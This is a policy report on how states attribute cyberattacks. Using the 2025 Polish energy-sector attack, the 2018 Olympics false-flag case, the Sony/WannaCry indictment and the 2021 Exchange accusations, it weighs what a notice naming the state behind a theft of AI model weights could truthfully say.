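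Blaming the wrong state in the first few days could have damaged the diplomatic thaw that was starting between North and South Korea, whose athletes had marched together at the ceremony the attack disrupted. If South Korea had been required to send other states a notice naming its main suspect within 72 hours, the forged clues could have led it to accuse North Korea. A thief of model weights could plant the same kind of clues, and would have more reason to do so if the victim had to name a suspect quickly.

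No published analysis of the Polish attack reports signs of forgery. Both suspected groups were Russian, so a forger could have shifted the blame to another country only by imitating one of them from outside Russia.

### The accusations of July 2026

On 13 July 2026, 196 days after the attack, the EU and the UK blamed Centre 16. The *Statement by the High Representative on behalf of the European Union*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), accused Centre 16 of "disruptive sabotage operations" in Poland, including against heat and power plants. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* also attributed the attack on Poland's energy grid to Centre 16. The UK listed Static Tundra and Berserk Bear as other names for Centre 16, according to Holyrood (2026), so it had accepted CERT Polska's attribution rather than ESET's.

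Allies acting together still chose different wording. NATO's *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (2026) condemned Russia's cyber activities in general. The full text, reprinted in HSToday's *NATO’s North Atlantic Council Condems Russia’s Malicious Cyber Activities*, only "take[s] note" of the EU and UK statements and mentions neither the FSB nor Poland. The French Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026) was more specific, identifying Unit 61240, part of Centre 16, as responsible for spying on French targets. The Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) welcomed the EU and NATO texts and summarised what the EU had said about Centre 16 but, surprisingly, did not mention the December attack.

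The EU and UK announcements gave no confidence level and no technical evidence for blaming Centre 16. Their agreement with CERT Polska could mean that intelligence agencies had confirmed its findings independently, or that the governments had largely relied on them. Outsiders can't tell which, and no one has publicly disproved ESET's attribution.

The reason for the delay is also unclear. CERT Polska published its evidence against Static Tundra on day 32, and the governments named the organisation behind that group 164 days later. They may have spent the time checking the evidence, agreeing the wording or preparing sanctions. The EU statement also covered years of operations in other countries, so the EU may have held back Poland's case until the others were ready. The 196 days are therefore a poor estimate of how long it takes to identify an attacker.

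Some facts were still in doubt after the extra time. The UK said that the attack could have left 500,000 people without electricity, but CERT Polska had described a plant that supplied heat to nearly that many customers, and RBC-Ukraine had quoted Tusk as warning about a loss of heating.

The EU imposed sanctions on nine people and four organisations, while the UK targeted 24 people and organisations. EEAS's *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026) called the EU's package its largest yet against cyber activities and the first it had adopted in parallel with the UK. *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts* (Koroleva, 2026) reported that the EU measures were asset freezes and travel bans.

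However, neither announcement described any of the sanctioned people as officers of Centre 16. The intelligence officers they mentioned belonged to the GRU, and the other targets included cybercriminals and, on the British list, ten people linked to Rybar, a Russian media company. Governments can blame an organisation without knowing which of its employees took part, but they need those people's names to freeze their assets. Similarly, if a notice of stolen weights named a state, most of the work of preparing sanctions would remain.

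Several European governments delivered the accusation in person. Germany and Finland each summoned the Russian ambassador, according to the news aggregator ThreatCluster's *Germany and EU Nations Condemn Russian Cyber Attacks* (2026). Dutch officials read the Russian ambassador a statement prepared in Brussels, and he rejected the charges, according to Moskva 24's *Посол РФ в Нидерландах отверг обвинения в кибератаках в адрес Москвы* (2026). France summoned Russia's chargé d'affaires on 17 July, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Summoning of the chargé d'affaires of the Russian Federation's embassy in France* (2026).

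Russia denied the accusations. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that such accusations never came with evidence and that Russia had learned to live with tens of thousands of sanctions. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Песков* (2026), which reported his comments, also reported that in early June Vladimir Putin had dismissed European claims about Russian cyberattacks as always resting on "highly likely", using the English phrase common in British assessments. On 17 July the Russian foreign ministry also complained that the West had offered no concrete evidence, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД* (2026).

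The accusers seem to have gained little by leaving a confidence level out of the July statements. Putin's remark suggests a reason for omitting it, since the accused can treat any admission of doubt as proof that there is no case. But Russia gave much the same reply to the July statements, even though they expressed no such doubt about Centre 16. Without a confidence level, other governments also had one less way to judge the claim.

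### The second heat and power plant

On 8 August, nearly four weeks after the accusations, CERT Polska published a detailed account of an attack on another heat and power plant, which serves about 50,000 residents. This attack also took place on 29 December. Tusk had mentioned two plants in January, and the EU had referred to "plants" in July, but the January technical report covered only the larger one. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) called the whole operation "considerably more complex than initially believed".

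At the smaller plant, the attackers shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. Staff restored them quickly enough that customers lost neither heat nor electricity. Because contractors were doing maintenance, the operator assumed that one of them had made a mistake, and it reported the interruption for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it already knew about the other attacks. If a government had been required to send notices only about confirmed attacks, it would at first have had nothing to report about this plant. An AI developer could similarly mistake a theft for a technical fault, for instance by attributing an unusually large data transfer to a misconfigured backup.

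The investigation took more than three months. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes how the team worked backwards from the damaged equipment. The attackers had broken into a wind farm's firewall, moved from there to a mobile router, and used the grid operator's private mobile network to reach a controller at the plant that still had its default password. They then disabled that controller so thoroughly that the laboratory could not recover any data from it. The plant's staff had also accidentally deleted logs when they reset other controllers to get the turbine running again.

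Investigators could reconstruct the route partly because the router at the wind farm ran old software that kept its records after a factory reset. With newer software, they might never have learned how the attackers got in. The attackers used no malware at this plant (The Hacker News, 2026), so analysts had no wiper to compare with Sandworm's.

The follow-up report does not name the attacker. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* pointed this out because governments had formally blamed the FSB for the wider campaign the month before. The EU's reference to "plants" probably included the smaller plant, but CERT Polska kept its technical findings separate from the governments' accusation.

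By then, some publications were still using the first name given for the attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian-Linked Hackers Accessed Polish Power Plant OT Network Through Private APN* (2026) attributed the attack in CERT Polska's January report to Sandworm, although that report had linked it to Static Tundra and the EU and UK had since blamed Centre 16. This specialist publication had missed the correction for six months, and a foreign ministry that files away the first notice it receives can do the same.

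### What Poland could truthfully have written, and when

The Polish and Olympic investigations moved at a similar pace during the first month, and then diverged by more than two years.

| Days after the attack | Poland, 2025–26 | Winter Olympics, 2018–20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2–3 | CERT Polska dates its rule for detecting DynoWiper (day 2) | Cisco describes the malware without naming a culprit (day 3) |
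| 15–17 | Ministers blame Russia | Unnamed US officials blame the GRU (day 15) |
| 25–32 | ESET names Sandworm (day 25), and CERT Polska names Static Tundra (day 32) | Kaspersky exposes the false North Korean clue (day 27) |
| 196 | The EU and UK blame the FSB's Centre 16 | No formal accusation yet |
| 222 | CERT Polska describes the attack on the second plant | No formal accusation yet |
| 983 | Not yet reached | The US and UK formally blame the GRU |

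Poland was not required to send other states a notice like the one proposed for stolen weights. If it had been required to, it could probably have written something like the following at each stage. The wording is a reconstruction, because exactly what investigators knew on each day is not public.

| Time after the attack | A truthful notice |
| --- | --- |
| 24 hours (30 December) | "Someone has deliberately damaged equipment at wind and solar farms and tried to wipe computers at a large heat and power plant. We have not established who did it." |
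| 72 hours (1 January) | "The attached rule detects the wiper. We have still not established who used it." |
| 30 days (28 January) | "We believe that a group linked to Russian intelligence was responsible. We have not established which service it works for." |
| 200 days (17 July) | "We hold the FSB's Centre 16 responsible, as do the EU and the UK. The attackers also hit a second, smaller plant." |

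The most useful part of the warning was CERT Polska's detection rule, which was ready long before the attacker was named. The rule is dated 31 December, two days after the attack, although the team published it with its report a month later. An energy company in another country could have used it to search its computers for DynoWiper without knowing anything about Sandworm or Centre 16.

A notice that named a specific intelligence service on day 30 could easily have been wrong. ESET had publicly attributed the attack to Sandworm by then, but CERT Polska did not publish its report until two days later. If Poland had followed ESET and named the GRU, it would have had to withdraw the accusation in July or contradict its allies. Companies' final reports on the attack under NIS2 would have been due around the start of February, in the middle of this dispute.

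Polish officials surely suspected Russia from the start, so a rule requiring the sender to name any suspected state would have made them name Russia on the first day, even without technical evidence. If the later accusations are correct, they would have been right about the country. But other governments would have learned little from a suspicion based on motive, since Poland would probably have suspected Russia of almost any attack on its power supply. At the Olympics, at least two states had a motive: North Korea, South Korea's long-standing enemy, and Russia, whose team had been banned over doping. For the weights of a leading AI model, the list would be longer still, because any state with enough chips to run the model would have a reason to want them.

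## The case against Park Jin Hyok: would published evidence satisfy a court?

The EU and the UK published no technical evidence when they blamed the FSB's Centre 16 in July 2026. The United States had been far more open when it charged Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, on 6 September 2018. In a 172-page statement, an FBI agent explained how investigators had linked him to three of the decade's best-known cyberattacks. Park was probably in North Korea, according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korean programmer charged in Sony hack, WannaCry attack* (2018), so a trial was unlikely. But two international lawyers later used the statement to ask whether its evidence would be enough to hold North Korea itself responsible.

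The first of the three attacks hit Sony Pictures in November 2014, shortly before the studio was due to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader. Hackers stole films and confidential data and disabled thousands of computers. In February 2016, hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. In May 2017, ransomware called WannaCry spread to about 300,000 computers in 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments.

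### Early doubts about the Sony accusation

The FBI first blamed North Korea for the Sony attack on 19 December 2014, 25 days after the hackers disabled the company's computers. In a short statement, it cited similarities to earlier North Korean malware, links to North Korean internet addresses, and a resemblance to a 2013 attack on South Korean banks and broadcasters. The FBI said it could not share everything because it had to protect its sources.

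Many security specialists were unconvinced. Hackers reuse each other's code and servers, and the first message to Sony's executives had demanded money without mentioning the film. Norse, an American security company, suspected a former Sony employee. The FBI's director, James Comey, replied in January 2015 that the hackers had sometimes forgotten to hide their location and connected directly from North Korea, but he released no records that outsiders could check. Kristen Eichensehr, an American law professor, later called the original accusation "thinly supported" in Just Security's *Cyberattack Attribution and International Law*.

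The government had better evidence than it published. The New York Times reported in January 2015 that the National Security Agency had been inside North Korean networks since 2010, and that what it saw there helped convince President Obama. The doubters were right that the public case was weak, but they could not know how strong the secret evidence was. If a notice of stolen weights named a state without giving evidence, its recipients would also be unable to judge how strong the case was.

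### What the FBI published in 2018

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2018) draws on about 100 search warrants for some 1,000 email and social media accounts, and on about 85 formal requests to other countries for evidence. It also weakens the theory that the Sony attack was ordinary extortion, because the hackers had been sending deceptive emails to people connected with *The Interview* since September 2014, two months before the demand for money.

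The FBI used shared code to link the three attacks. Malware found at Sony and two Asian banks contained the same table of data as the earliest version of WannaCry, which helped disguise the programs' communications as ordinary encrypted web traffic. The FBI concluded that the programmers had access to the same private library of code. Such similarities can mislead, as the forged clues in the Winter Olympics attack had shown a few months earlier. Two other clues were even weaker. The author of WannaCry's ransom notes had Korean fonts installed and had apparently set the computer to a time zone that South Korea also uses.

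The internet addresses are harder to explain away. North Korea had only 1,024 addresses assigned directly to it, and until the end of 2015 the hackers mostly used four of them, each for different tasks. One was linked to malware that attacked banks, and another to accounts that sent deceptive emails. By late March 2016, the activity from each address had moved to a new one, higher than the old one by the same amount in all four cases. This looks like someone renumbering an office network. An outsider could have hijacked a computer in North Korea and worked through it, but would have had trouble imitating that move.

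Investigators linked the addresses to a person by comparing accounts. The hackers often used the alias "Kim Hyon Woo". An encrypted archive in one of the alias's email accounts was shared with only one other account, which Park had used under his own name. Some of the accounts also appeared in each other's address books. In 2011, Park's department head emailed Park's résumé and photograph to a client in Dalian, China, where Park did ordinary programming work until about 2013.

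He worked there for Chosun Expo, which the FBI called a front company for the North Korean government. A foreign investigative agency had told the FBI that the company earned money for a government hacking organisation known as Lab 110. A witness said that some employees in China had to send most of their pay to the government, and that a political attaché watched them. One email account used against Sony and Bangladesh Bank was also used in trade negotiations by someone who presented himself as a former North Korean diplomat.

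The evidence is weaker for WannaCry than for the attacks on Sony and Bangladesh Bank. For those two, the FBI identified accounts that the hackers had used in the attacks themselves. For the version of WannaCry that spread worldwide, the FBI had to rely mainly on similarities to two earlier versions and on the servers those versions had used.

Outsiders could also check only part of the published case. Security companies had their own samples of the malware, and some had already published the similarities. But nobody outside the investigation could inspect the email accounts that connected Park to the alias. The FBI could get them because the hackers used American services such as Gmail, which have to obey American warrants. A thief of model weights who avoided such services would leave much less evidence of this kind, and a government whose country has no large email providers would find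 it harder to collect.

### When a hacker's act counts as the state's

*Attribution of Cyber Operations*, a 2020 study by Mikanagi and Mačák in the Cambridge International Law Journal, examines whether the FBI's statement, if entirely true, would make the attacks acts of North Korea under the articles on state responsibility. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed the articles in 2001. They aren't a treaty, but courts and governments accept most of them as customary law, which binds states generally.

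Under Article 4, a state is responsible for what its organs do, including its army, police and intelligence services. It remains responsible when an official exceeds his orders, but not when he acts purely for himself. If an intelligence officer stole model weights on his own initiative using his agency's systems, his government would probably be responsible, but probably not if he stole them from home to sell.

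The FBI's summary described Park as a programmer employed by the government, which would have made him part of a state organ. But the rest of its statement showed that he worked for Chosun Expo. Mikanagi and Mačák found no direct evidence that he held a government post or that North Korean law had given the company public powers. Such powers could have made the company's acts attributable to the state under Article 5.

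Article 8 covers people outside the government who act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. The study treated these as alternatives:

- Instructions would mean that the government had specifically told the hackers to carry out these attacks. No such order had come to light.
- Direction would mean that the government led the hackers through a continuing relationship of authority. The salary payments and the political attaché pointed this way but were not enough by themselves.
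- Control would mean that the government could start the operation, determine how it went and stop it. The FBI thought the government had probably approved the hackers' internet use, but that falls well short of controlling an attack.

The test for control comes from the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which settles disputes between states. In 1986 it ruled that the United States was not responsible for all the acts of the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, although it had financed, trained and equipped them. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later used a looser test, under which a state is responsible for an organised armed group if the state supports the group and helps plan its activities. Chen and colleagues, the Chinese and European lawyers, think the looser test may suit hacking better but that it is too early to call it the law. Many hacker groups might not meet even the looser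 test, because they are not organised enough.

Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for an act afterwards if it both acknowledges the act and adopts it as its own. North Korea praised the attack on Sony as "righteous" but denied any part in it, so this rule did not apply either. Under the same rule, a government does not become responsible for a theft of model weights merely by benefiting from it. If a criminal gang stole a model and an intelligence service bought the copy, the notice could truthfully say that the state had the weights, but the theft would probably not be the state's act.

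Mikanagi and Mačák concluded that the published evidence, even taken at face value, did not directly meet any of these tests. They did not find that North Korea was innocent. The FBI was seeking an arrest warrant for one man and had little reason to set out everything it knew about his government.

The U.S. Department of Justice later made a stronger allegation in *Three North Korean Military Hackers Indicted in Wide-Ranging Scheme to Commit Cyberattacks* (2021), that Park and two other men belonged to units of the Reconnaissance General Bureau, a North Korean military intelligence agency. If that is true and they were acting in their official roles, Article 4 applies and nobody needs to prove that North Korea instructed or controlled them. Proof of who employed Park could therefore matter more in court than hundreds of links between email accounts. But prosecutors did not say in the announcement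 how they knew that he belonged to the agency.

### How much proof a court would want

The FBI only had to show probable cause, meaning a fair probability that Park had committed the crimes. American courts don't require that probability to exceed 50 percent. The ICJ has no single standard, but it has generally asked for more proof for more serious accusations. The table shows the standards that Mikanagi and Mačák drew from the ICJ's cases.

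| Standard | What the accuser must show | Where the ICJ has used it or something close to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully conclusive evidence, close to "beyond reasonable doubt" | No reasonable doubt remains | Genocide |
| Clear and convincing evidence | The claim is highly probable | Use of armed force |
| Preponderance of evidence | The claim is more likely than not | Borders and maritime boundaries |

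Most hacking falls between the last two rows because it is less serious than an armed attack but more serious than a disagreement about a border. Both standards have problems, according to the study. A low one could encourage flimsy or deliberately false accusations, and a high one could protect any state that refuses to let investigators in. The same problem would arise with stolen weights. An accusation that a government considered "highly likely" would pass the lowest standard and might pass the middle one, but would fail the highest.

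The ICJ does make allowances when the accused state controls the evidence. In 1946, mines damaged two British warships in the Corfu Channel, off Albania, and killed 44 sailors. Britain could not prove who had laid them. The court rejected its claim that Albania had arranged for Yugoslavia to do so. But it inferred from Albania's close watch on the channel that Albania must have known about the mines, and held it responsible for failing to warn ships. The judges said that a victim state without access to direct proof could rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided that the facts were linked and led logically to a single conclusion.

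Mikanagi and Mačák thought judges might similarly infer more from the Park evidence as a whole than from any one part of it, especially if North Korea refused to cooperate. The ICJ cannot force a government to hand over documents, but it can draw conclusions from a refusal.

They also saw a possible case against North Korea for failing to stop the attacks, whoever ordered them. The hackers worked from North Korean territory, and the government watches internet use so closely that it probably knew. The equivalent notice would accuse a state of knowing about a theft and letting it happen. That accusation may be easier to prove, but governments disagree about whether international law requires them to stop hackers on their territory. In 2015, UN experts listed this as a voluntary norm.

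A standard of proof that rises with the consequences may suit a weight breach notice better than a fixed one. The Dutch government holds that, for attribution in general, a state needs more proof when the alleged breach and the planned response are more serious. Under this standard, a state would need less certainty about the thief to ask a neighbour to check its data centres for a stolen model than to retaliate. The weakness is that the sender cannot control what recipients do with the name.

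### Whether an accuser must publish its evidence

The main Western governments say that, outside court, a state need not disclose the evidence behind an accusation. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Attribution*, an online guide to international law on hacking, lists this as the position of the UK (2018), France (2019), the Netherlands (2019) and Canada (2022), and of the US State Department's legal adviser (2016). France adds that evidence makes an accusation more credible, and the Netherlands accepts that a state may have to produce it if the dispute reaches a court.

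A UN group of government experts, which included Russia and China, wrote in 2015 that accusations of wrongful acts by states "should be substantiated", and its successor repeated this in 2021. Russia wants to make the rule legally binding and says nobody should publicly accuse a state without technical evidence. Russia is one of the most frequently accused states, so it has an obvious interest in such a rule, but its argument may still be right.

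The two positions are more compatible than they sound, because a government can substantiate an accusation by showing the evidence to the accused state, a few allies or a court instead of publishing it. Germany, which also denies a duty to publish, says that accusers should give information and reasons and, if circumstances allow, try to clarify the matter with the accused. The UK sometimes makes its accusations only to the country concerned. A confidential notice could work the same way if the sender gave the underlying records only to recipients it trusts.

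Eichensehr (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*, argues that international law should set a stricter rule. Any state that publicly accuses another of a cyberattack would have to release enough evidence for others to cross-check or corroborate the claim. Other governments, companies and academics could then catch mistakes and lies. She also argues that accusations have become one of the best public sources on how states behave online. False accusations could therefore distort customary law, which depends partly on what states do.

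The usual objection to publishing evidence is that it would expose intelligence sources. If North Korea had learned in December 2014 how the National Security Agency (NSA) was watching it, it could have closed off that access. Eichensehr replies in Just Security that governments already publish a good deal of evidence, and that companies and universities identify hackers without secret sources. That is often true, but it doesn't help when the decisive evidence is secret. The FBI took nearly four years to publish a detailed case over Sony that did not depend on the NSA's access. Under Eichensehr's rule, the United States might have had to stay silent until then, or accuse North Korea earlier on evidence that experts had found unconvincing.

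Her rule also covers only public accusations, so a government could avoid it by naming the state in a confidential notice. An error could be hardest to catch there, because independent researchers would never see the claim. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, more modestly recommends that investigators state how confident they are in their conclusions, which would work for both public accusations and confidential notices.

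The views of the Chinese and European lawyers are useful here because a notice might have to work between governments that don't trust each other. According to the Chen and colleagues report, no state that has published a position on the law says that accusers must currently disclose their evidence. The two teams also agreed that the law does not require an accused state to prove its innocence, even if the attack came from its own networks. They disagreed about much of the rest:

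- The Chinese team held that an accusing state should generally carry the burden of proof even outside court, and should reach some minimum standard before taking countermeasures. The European team thought that the law sets no specific standard outside court. A state acts at its own risk, and may break the law itself if it retaliates against the wrong country.
- The Chinese team held that governments should not base public accusations on evidence they obtained unlawfully. The European team thought that they could, but would still be answerable for how they got it.

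The disagreement about unlawful evidence could matter a great deal after a theft of weights, because breaking into the suspect's computers may be the surest way to find out who has the file. In the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 05*, a hypothetical victim state does this after the suspected state refuses to help, and discovers that the suspected state's military took part in some of the attacks. On the Chinese team's view, the victim could not properly use that discovery in a public accusation.

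A government that names the wrong state but takes no further action may not have broken international law. The Chinese team pointed this out, and also warned that such mistakes could damage the accuser's reputation. International law therefore provides little protection against careless naming, so any safeguards would have to come from the rules for the notice.

### Why a correct name may describe no legal wrong

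Even perfect proof of who took the weights would not show that the state had broken international law. A state is responsible only if an act is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations, and it is unclear which obligation a quiet theft would breach. No general treaty bans peacetime spying, and most governments do it. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential study by an international group of legal experts, concluded that cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, although the way a state carries it out may be.

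Two rules of international law might apply to a theft of weights. The first forbids states to intervene in each other's affairs, but intervention requires coercion, and copying a file does not force the victim's government to do anything. The second would make violating another state's sovereignty online unlawful in itself. France and the Netherlands accept this rule, but the UK does not think it exists. Even the states that accept it have not settled whether secretly copying data breaks it. The case for a breach would be stronger if the thief also damaged equipment or wiped the developer's systems, as the hackers did at Sony.

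Political promises fill only part of the gap. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. The promise was not legally binding and did not cover theft for military or intelligence purposes, which could easily be the reason for stealing a frontier model. When the United States accused Chinese hackers of stealing commercial secrets in July 2020, a senior official said that state-sponsored theft of intellectual property violated "norms of acceptable state behavior". Eichensehr noted in Just Security that week that governments rarely say the hacking they condemn breaks international law.

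Accusing the state of failing to stop the theft would not avoid this difficulty. Under the version of the duty that Mikanagi and Mačák applied, a state must stop hackers on its territory only if it would be unlawful for the state to do the same thing itself. If a state can lawfully spy, it may have no duty to stop a private group from doing so.

The victim could still respond with unfriendly but lawful measures, such as expelling diplomats or refusing to sell chips, without proving a breach. It could also prosecute, because stealing trade secrets is a crime in many countries even when spying for a government does not clearly breach international law. Under American law, the link to a state can be part of the crime. Eichensehr points out that prosecutors can charge economic espionage only if the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents.

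## Microsoft Exchange, 2021: how allies name a state together

The United States acted alone when it charged Park Jin Hyok. Before it accused China of breaking into Microsoft Exchange email servers, its officials spent months persuading other governments to join in. The United States, the EU, NATO and several allies published statements on the same day in July 2021, but they did not all accuse China of the same thing, and NATO barely accused it of anything.

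Many organisations run Microsoft Exchange on their own servers to handle email. On 2 March 2021, Microsoft disclosed four flaws in Exchange that hackers were already using. According to *The 19th of July* (Soesanto, 2021), a close comparison of the allied statements, Microsoft attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group it called Hafnium, which it assessed to be state-sponsored and operating out of China. The thefts had seemed stealthy and selective until late February. Then hackers began planting web shells, small programs that let an intruder control a server remotely, on seemingly any Exchange server they could find. By 10 March, ESET had counted at least ten hacking groups exploiting the flaws.

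The governments' figures for the damage differed widely. Global Affairs Canada's *Statement on China's cyber campaigns* (2021) estimated that 400,000 servers were affected, while the UK government's *UK and allies hold Chinese state responsible for a pervasive pattern of hacking* put the number at over 250,000. The White House's *The United States, Joined by Allies and Partners, Attributes Malicious Cyber Activity* (2021) referred to tens of thousands of computers and networks. Some governments may have counted vulnerable servers and others servers that had been hacked, but they didn't say which they counted.

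### Why the accusation took 139 days

The allied statements came on 19 July, 139 days after Microsoft had pointed to China. Most organisations had protected themselves long before then. The UK government said Microsoft had reported that 92 percent of its customers had installed the fixes by the end of March. The FBI and CISA published a joint advisory on 10 March. In April, the US Justice Department announced a court-authorised operation to remove web shells that remained on hundreds of American computers.

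A senior American official explained the delay to reporters the evening before the announcement, in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Malicious Cyber Activity* (2021). The administration had wanted to have high confidence in its conclusion and to publish technical information at the same time. Most importantly, it had been sharing the details with allies and inviting them to join. When a reporter asked whether any country had declined, the official said only that more were expected to join in the coming weeks.

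The wish to publish everything together is a little worrying. Along with the accusation, American agencies released CISA's *Chinese State-Sponsored Cyber Operations*, an advisory on the hackers' methods. The official said the agencies were exposing more than 50 methods. If some of that material was new and ready earlier, network owners had to wait for it while diplomats finished their work.

### What each government wrote

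The accusations centred on the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence agency. Several texts also mentioned APT40 and APT31, two hacking groups that analysts had linked to China before the Exchange campaign. The table draws on the texts and, for Australia, New Zealand, Japan and Norway, on Soesanto's comparison.

| Author | Who was behind the Exchange campaign | Other accusations |
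| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Hackers "affiliated with" the MSS, with a high degree of confidence | The MSS used criminal contract hackers |
| Canada | The MSS ("confident") | APT40 almost certainly consists of elements of a regional MSS office |
| Australia | The MSS | The MSS used contract hackers who also stole for themselves |
| United Kingdom | Chinese state-backed actors ("almost certain") | The MSS was behind APT40 and APT31 |
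| New Zealand | Chinese state-sponsored actors | The MSS had links to APT40 |
| Norway | Actors operating from China, who broke into its parliament's email | None |
| EU | No named group or agency, only activity "from the territory of China" | APT40 and APT31 also operated from China |
| NATO | No view of its own | None |
| Japan | No mention of Exchange | The Chinese government was highly likely behind APT40 |

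Canada blamed the ministry itself, while the American word "affiliated" left open whether the hackers were employees or contractors. At the top of their press release, the British attributed APT31's activity to the MSS outright. Further down, their cyber security agency judged it only "likely" (roughly 55 to 75 percent on the British scale) that APT31 was a group of contractors working directly for the ministry.

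President Biden was softer on China than his own White House, accusing it only of knowing about the hacking and letting it happen. He told reporters that day that the Chinese government was "not doing this themselves" but was protecting the people who were, and perhaps accommodating them, according to The Phnom Penh Post's *Beijing*.

The Council of the EU's *China* (2021) urged the Chinese authorities to investigate and not to let hackers use their territory, but it did not say that any part of the Chinese state was involved. In *Borrell statement / malicious cyber activities from China*, Bütikofer, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU's foreign policy chief could not agree with the American secretary of state on whom to blame. He thought the lack of clarity weakened the whole effort.

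NATO did even less. It condemned malicious cyber activities in general and said, "We acknowledge national statements by Allies", naming Canada, the UK and the US as examples. It also offered China a constructive dialogue. Yet the American official had told reporters that this was "NATO's first public attribution to China" of this kind of activity. The Washington Post, CNN and others then reported that NATO had condemned Chinese hacking, but Soesanto points out that it had not. Anyone relying on those reports would have thought that all 30 NATO members had accused China.

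### The choices behind an accusation

A government has a good deal to decide before it publishes such a text. Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, studied 164 public accusations between May 2014 and May 2023, of which the United States made 109, Germany 32, Australia 17 and Japan 6. They identified 13 choices, which fall roughly into three groups:

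- How to make the accusation: the channel (such as a technical alert, a minister's statement or criminal charges), the agency that speaks, and whether to coordinate with other countries.
- What to include: a description of the operation, its severity, how precisely to identify the culprit, any message to the culprit, the evidence, and the level of certainty.
- How to justify it: the aims of the accusation, national policy, earlier accusations, and international norms.

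The four governments always described the operation, but they mentioned evidence only occasionally and a level of certainty rarely. Requiring both in any notice that names a state would therefore demand more than governments usually disclose in public. They may disclose more in private, but the study could not cover private accusations. Rupp and Paulus also found only limited agreement on how to name a state, even among these four broadly like-minded governments. A notice system that included China or Russia would start with less agreement.

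Governments can coordinate by making an accusation together, by supporting another country's accusation (with or without their own assessment), or by endorsing it later. Supporters can outnumber accusers. *Case studies in the attribution of cyber operations* (Kenny, 2020) lists seven states that accused Russia's GRU in October 2018 of a series of cyberattacks, and 15 other states and organisations that only supported them. Among the accusers, Britain and the Netherlands accused Russia of disregarding or undermining international law, while Australia and New Zealand did not mention international law, according to *Improving Transparency*, a report for the Inter-American Juridical Committee.

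### Why the allies disagreed

The allies differed in what evidence they had and in which attacks they were describing. Soesanto suggests Canada and Australia meant only Hafnium's first break-ins, while Britain and New Zealand included the other Chinese groups that followed. He suspects the United States had trouble establishing how Hafnium worked with the ministry. The governments did not explain their wording, so these are inferences from it.

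The EU also had no procedure for attributing an attack collectively. Its members differ in their ability to investigate, dislike sharing secret intelligence with 26 other governments, and want to keep control of their own foreign policy. All of them must agree to a declaration on behalf of the EU. National officials settle the text in a working group, and the Council then adopts it unless a government objects. NATO also needs every member's consent.

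Agreement can be hard to reach even inside one government. In Germany, the foreign, interior and defence ministries and the Chancellery must all agree before the country names a state, including when the EU wants a coordinated attribution. France generally avoided formal public accusations at the time. Two days after the allied statements, its cyber security agency warned of a large campaign against French organisations and identified the intruders by the label APT31.

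Each government also had its own priorities. Japan had only 194 vulnerable Exchange servers, out of about 167,000 worldwide, by one count from March 2021. European governments cared about APT31, which had targeted Finland's parliament, but among the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) only Britain mentioned it. The United States had charges ready against four alleged members of APT40. Soesanto thinks the United States used the outrage over Exchange to gather allies and then pressed them to mention APT40, against which it had better evidence. This theory would explain why the EU mentioned a group that had done little in Europe, but it is speculative.

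Trade may have mattered too, since China had become the EU's largest partner for trade in goods in 2020. But trade can't be the whole explanation, because China was also Australia's largest trading partner, and Australia blamed the ministry directly. China had already put heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine, so perhaps Australia had less to lose by doing so.

### Whether more accusers mean more proof

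A charge is harder to dismiss as one country's grudge when many countries make it. Whether their agreement also makes the charge more likely to be true depends on where they got their evidence.

Suppose other governments initially see a 50 percent chance that State X stole a model's weights, and that an investigation is four times as likely to point to X if X is guilty as if X is innocent. One investigation that points to X raises the probability to 80 percent, and three independent ones raise it to about 98 percent. But if three governments name X and two of them are repeating what the first told them, the probability is still 80 percent.

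Governments made this mistake before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, when American and British intelligence both relied on the same informant's reports of mobile biological weapons laboratories. German intelligence was handling the informant, who later admitted that he had made the reports up.

The Exchange accusations had some independent support. Microsoft had pointed to China before any of the governments did, and Norway had carried out its own intelligence review of the break-in at its parliament. But this evidence supported only the general claim that China was involved. The governments' biggest addition to Microsoft's account was the claim that the MSS was involved. The United States, Canada and Australia made that claim in their own national statements, and all three belong to the Five Eyes. The month before, Australia's cyber ambassador had told the country's parliament that its attribution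 process gathers intelligence from Five Eyes partners. The three accusations could therefore rest largely on the same secret source, and outsiders cannot check whether they do.

The disagreements are somewhat reassuring. Britain and New Zealand belong to the same alliance, but they did not blame the ministry for the Exchange campaign, which suggests they did more than copy the American text. If nine governments had signed an identical paragraph, we would know less about what each of them believed, though the statement would have looked more impressive.

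A joint notice could deal with this by having each signatory state whether it investigated the theft itself, examined a partner's evidence, or trusted the partner's conclusion. A second team that examines the evidence can catch errors, but this adds less than a second investigation.

### China's reply and the missing penalties

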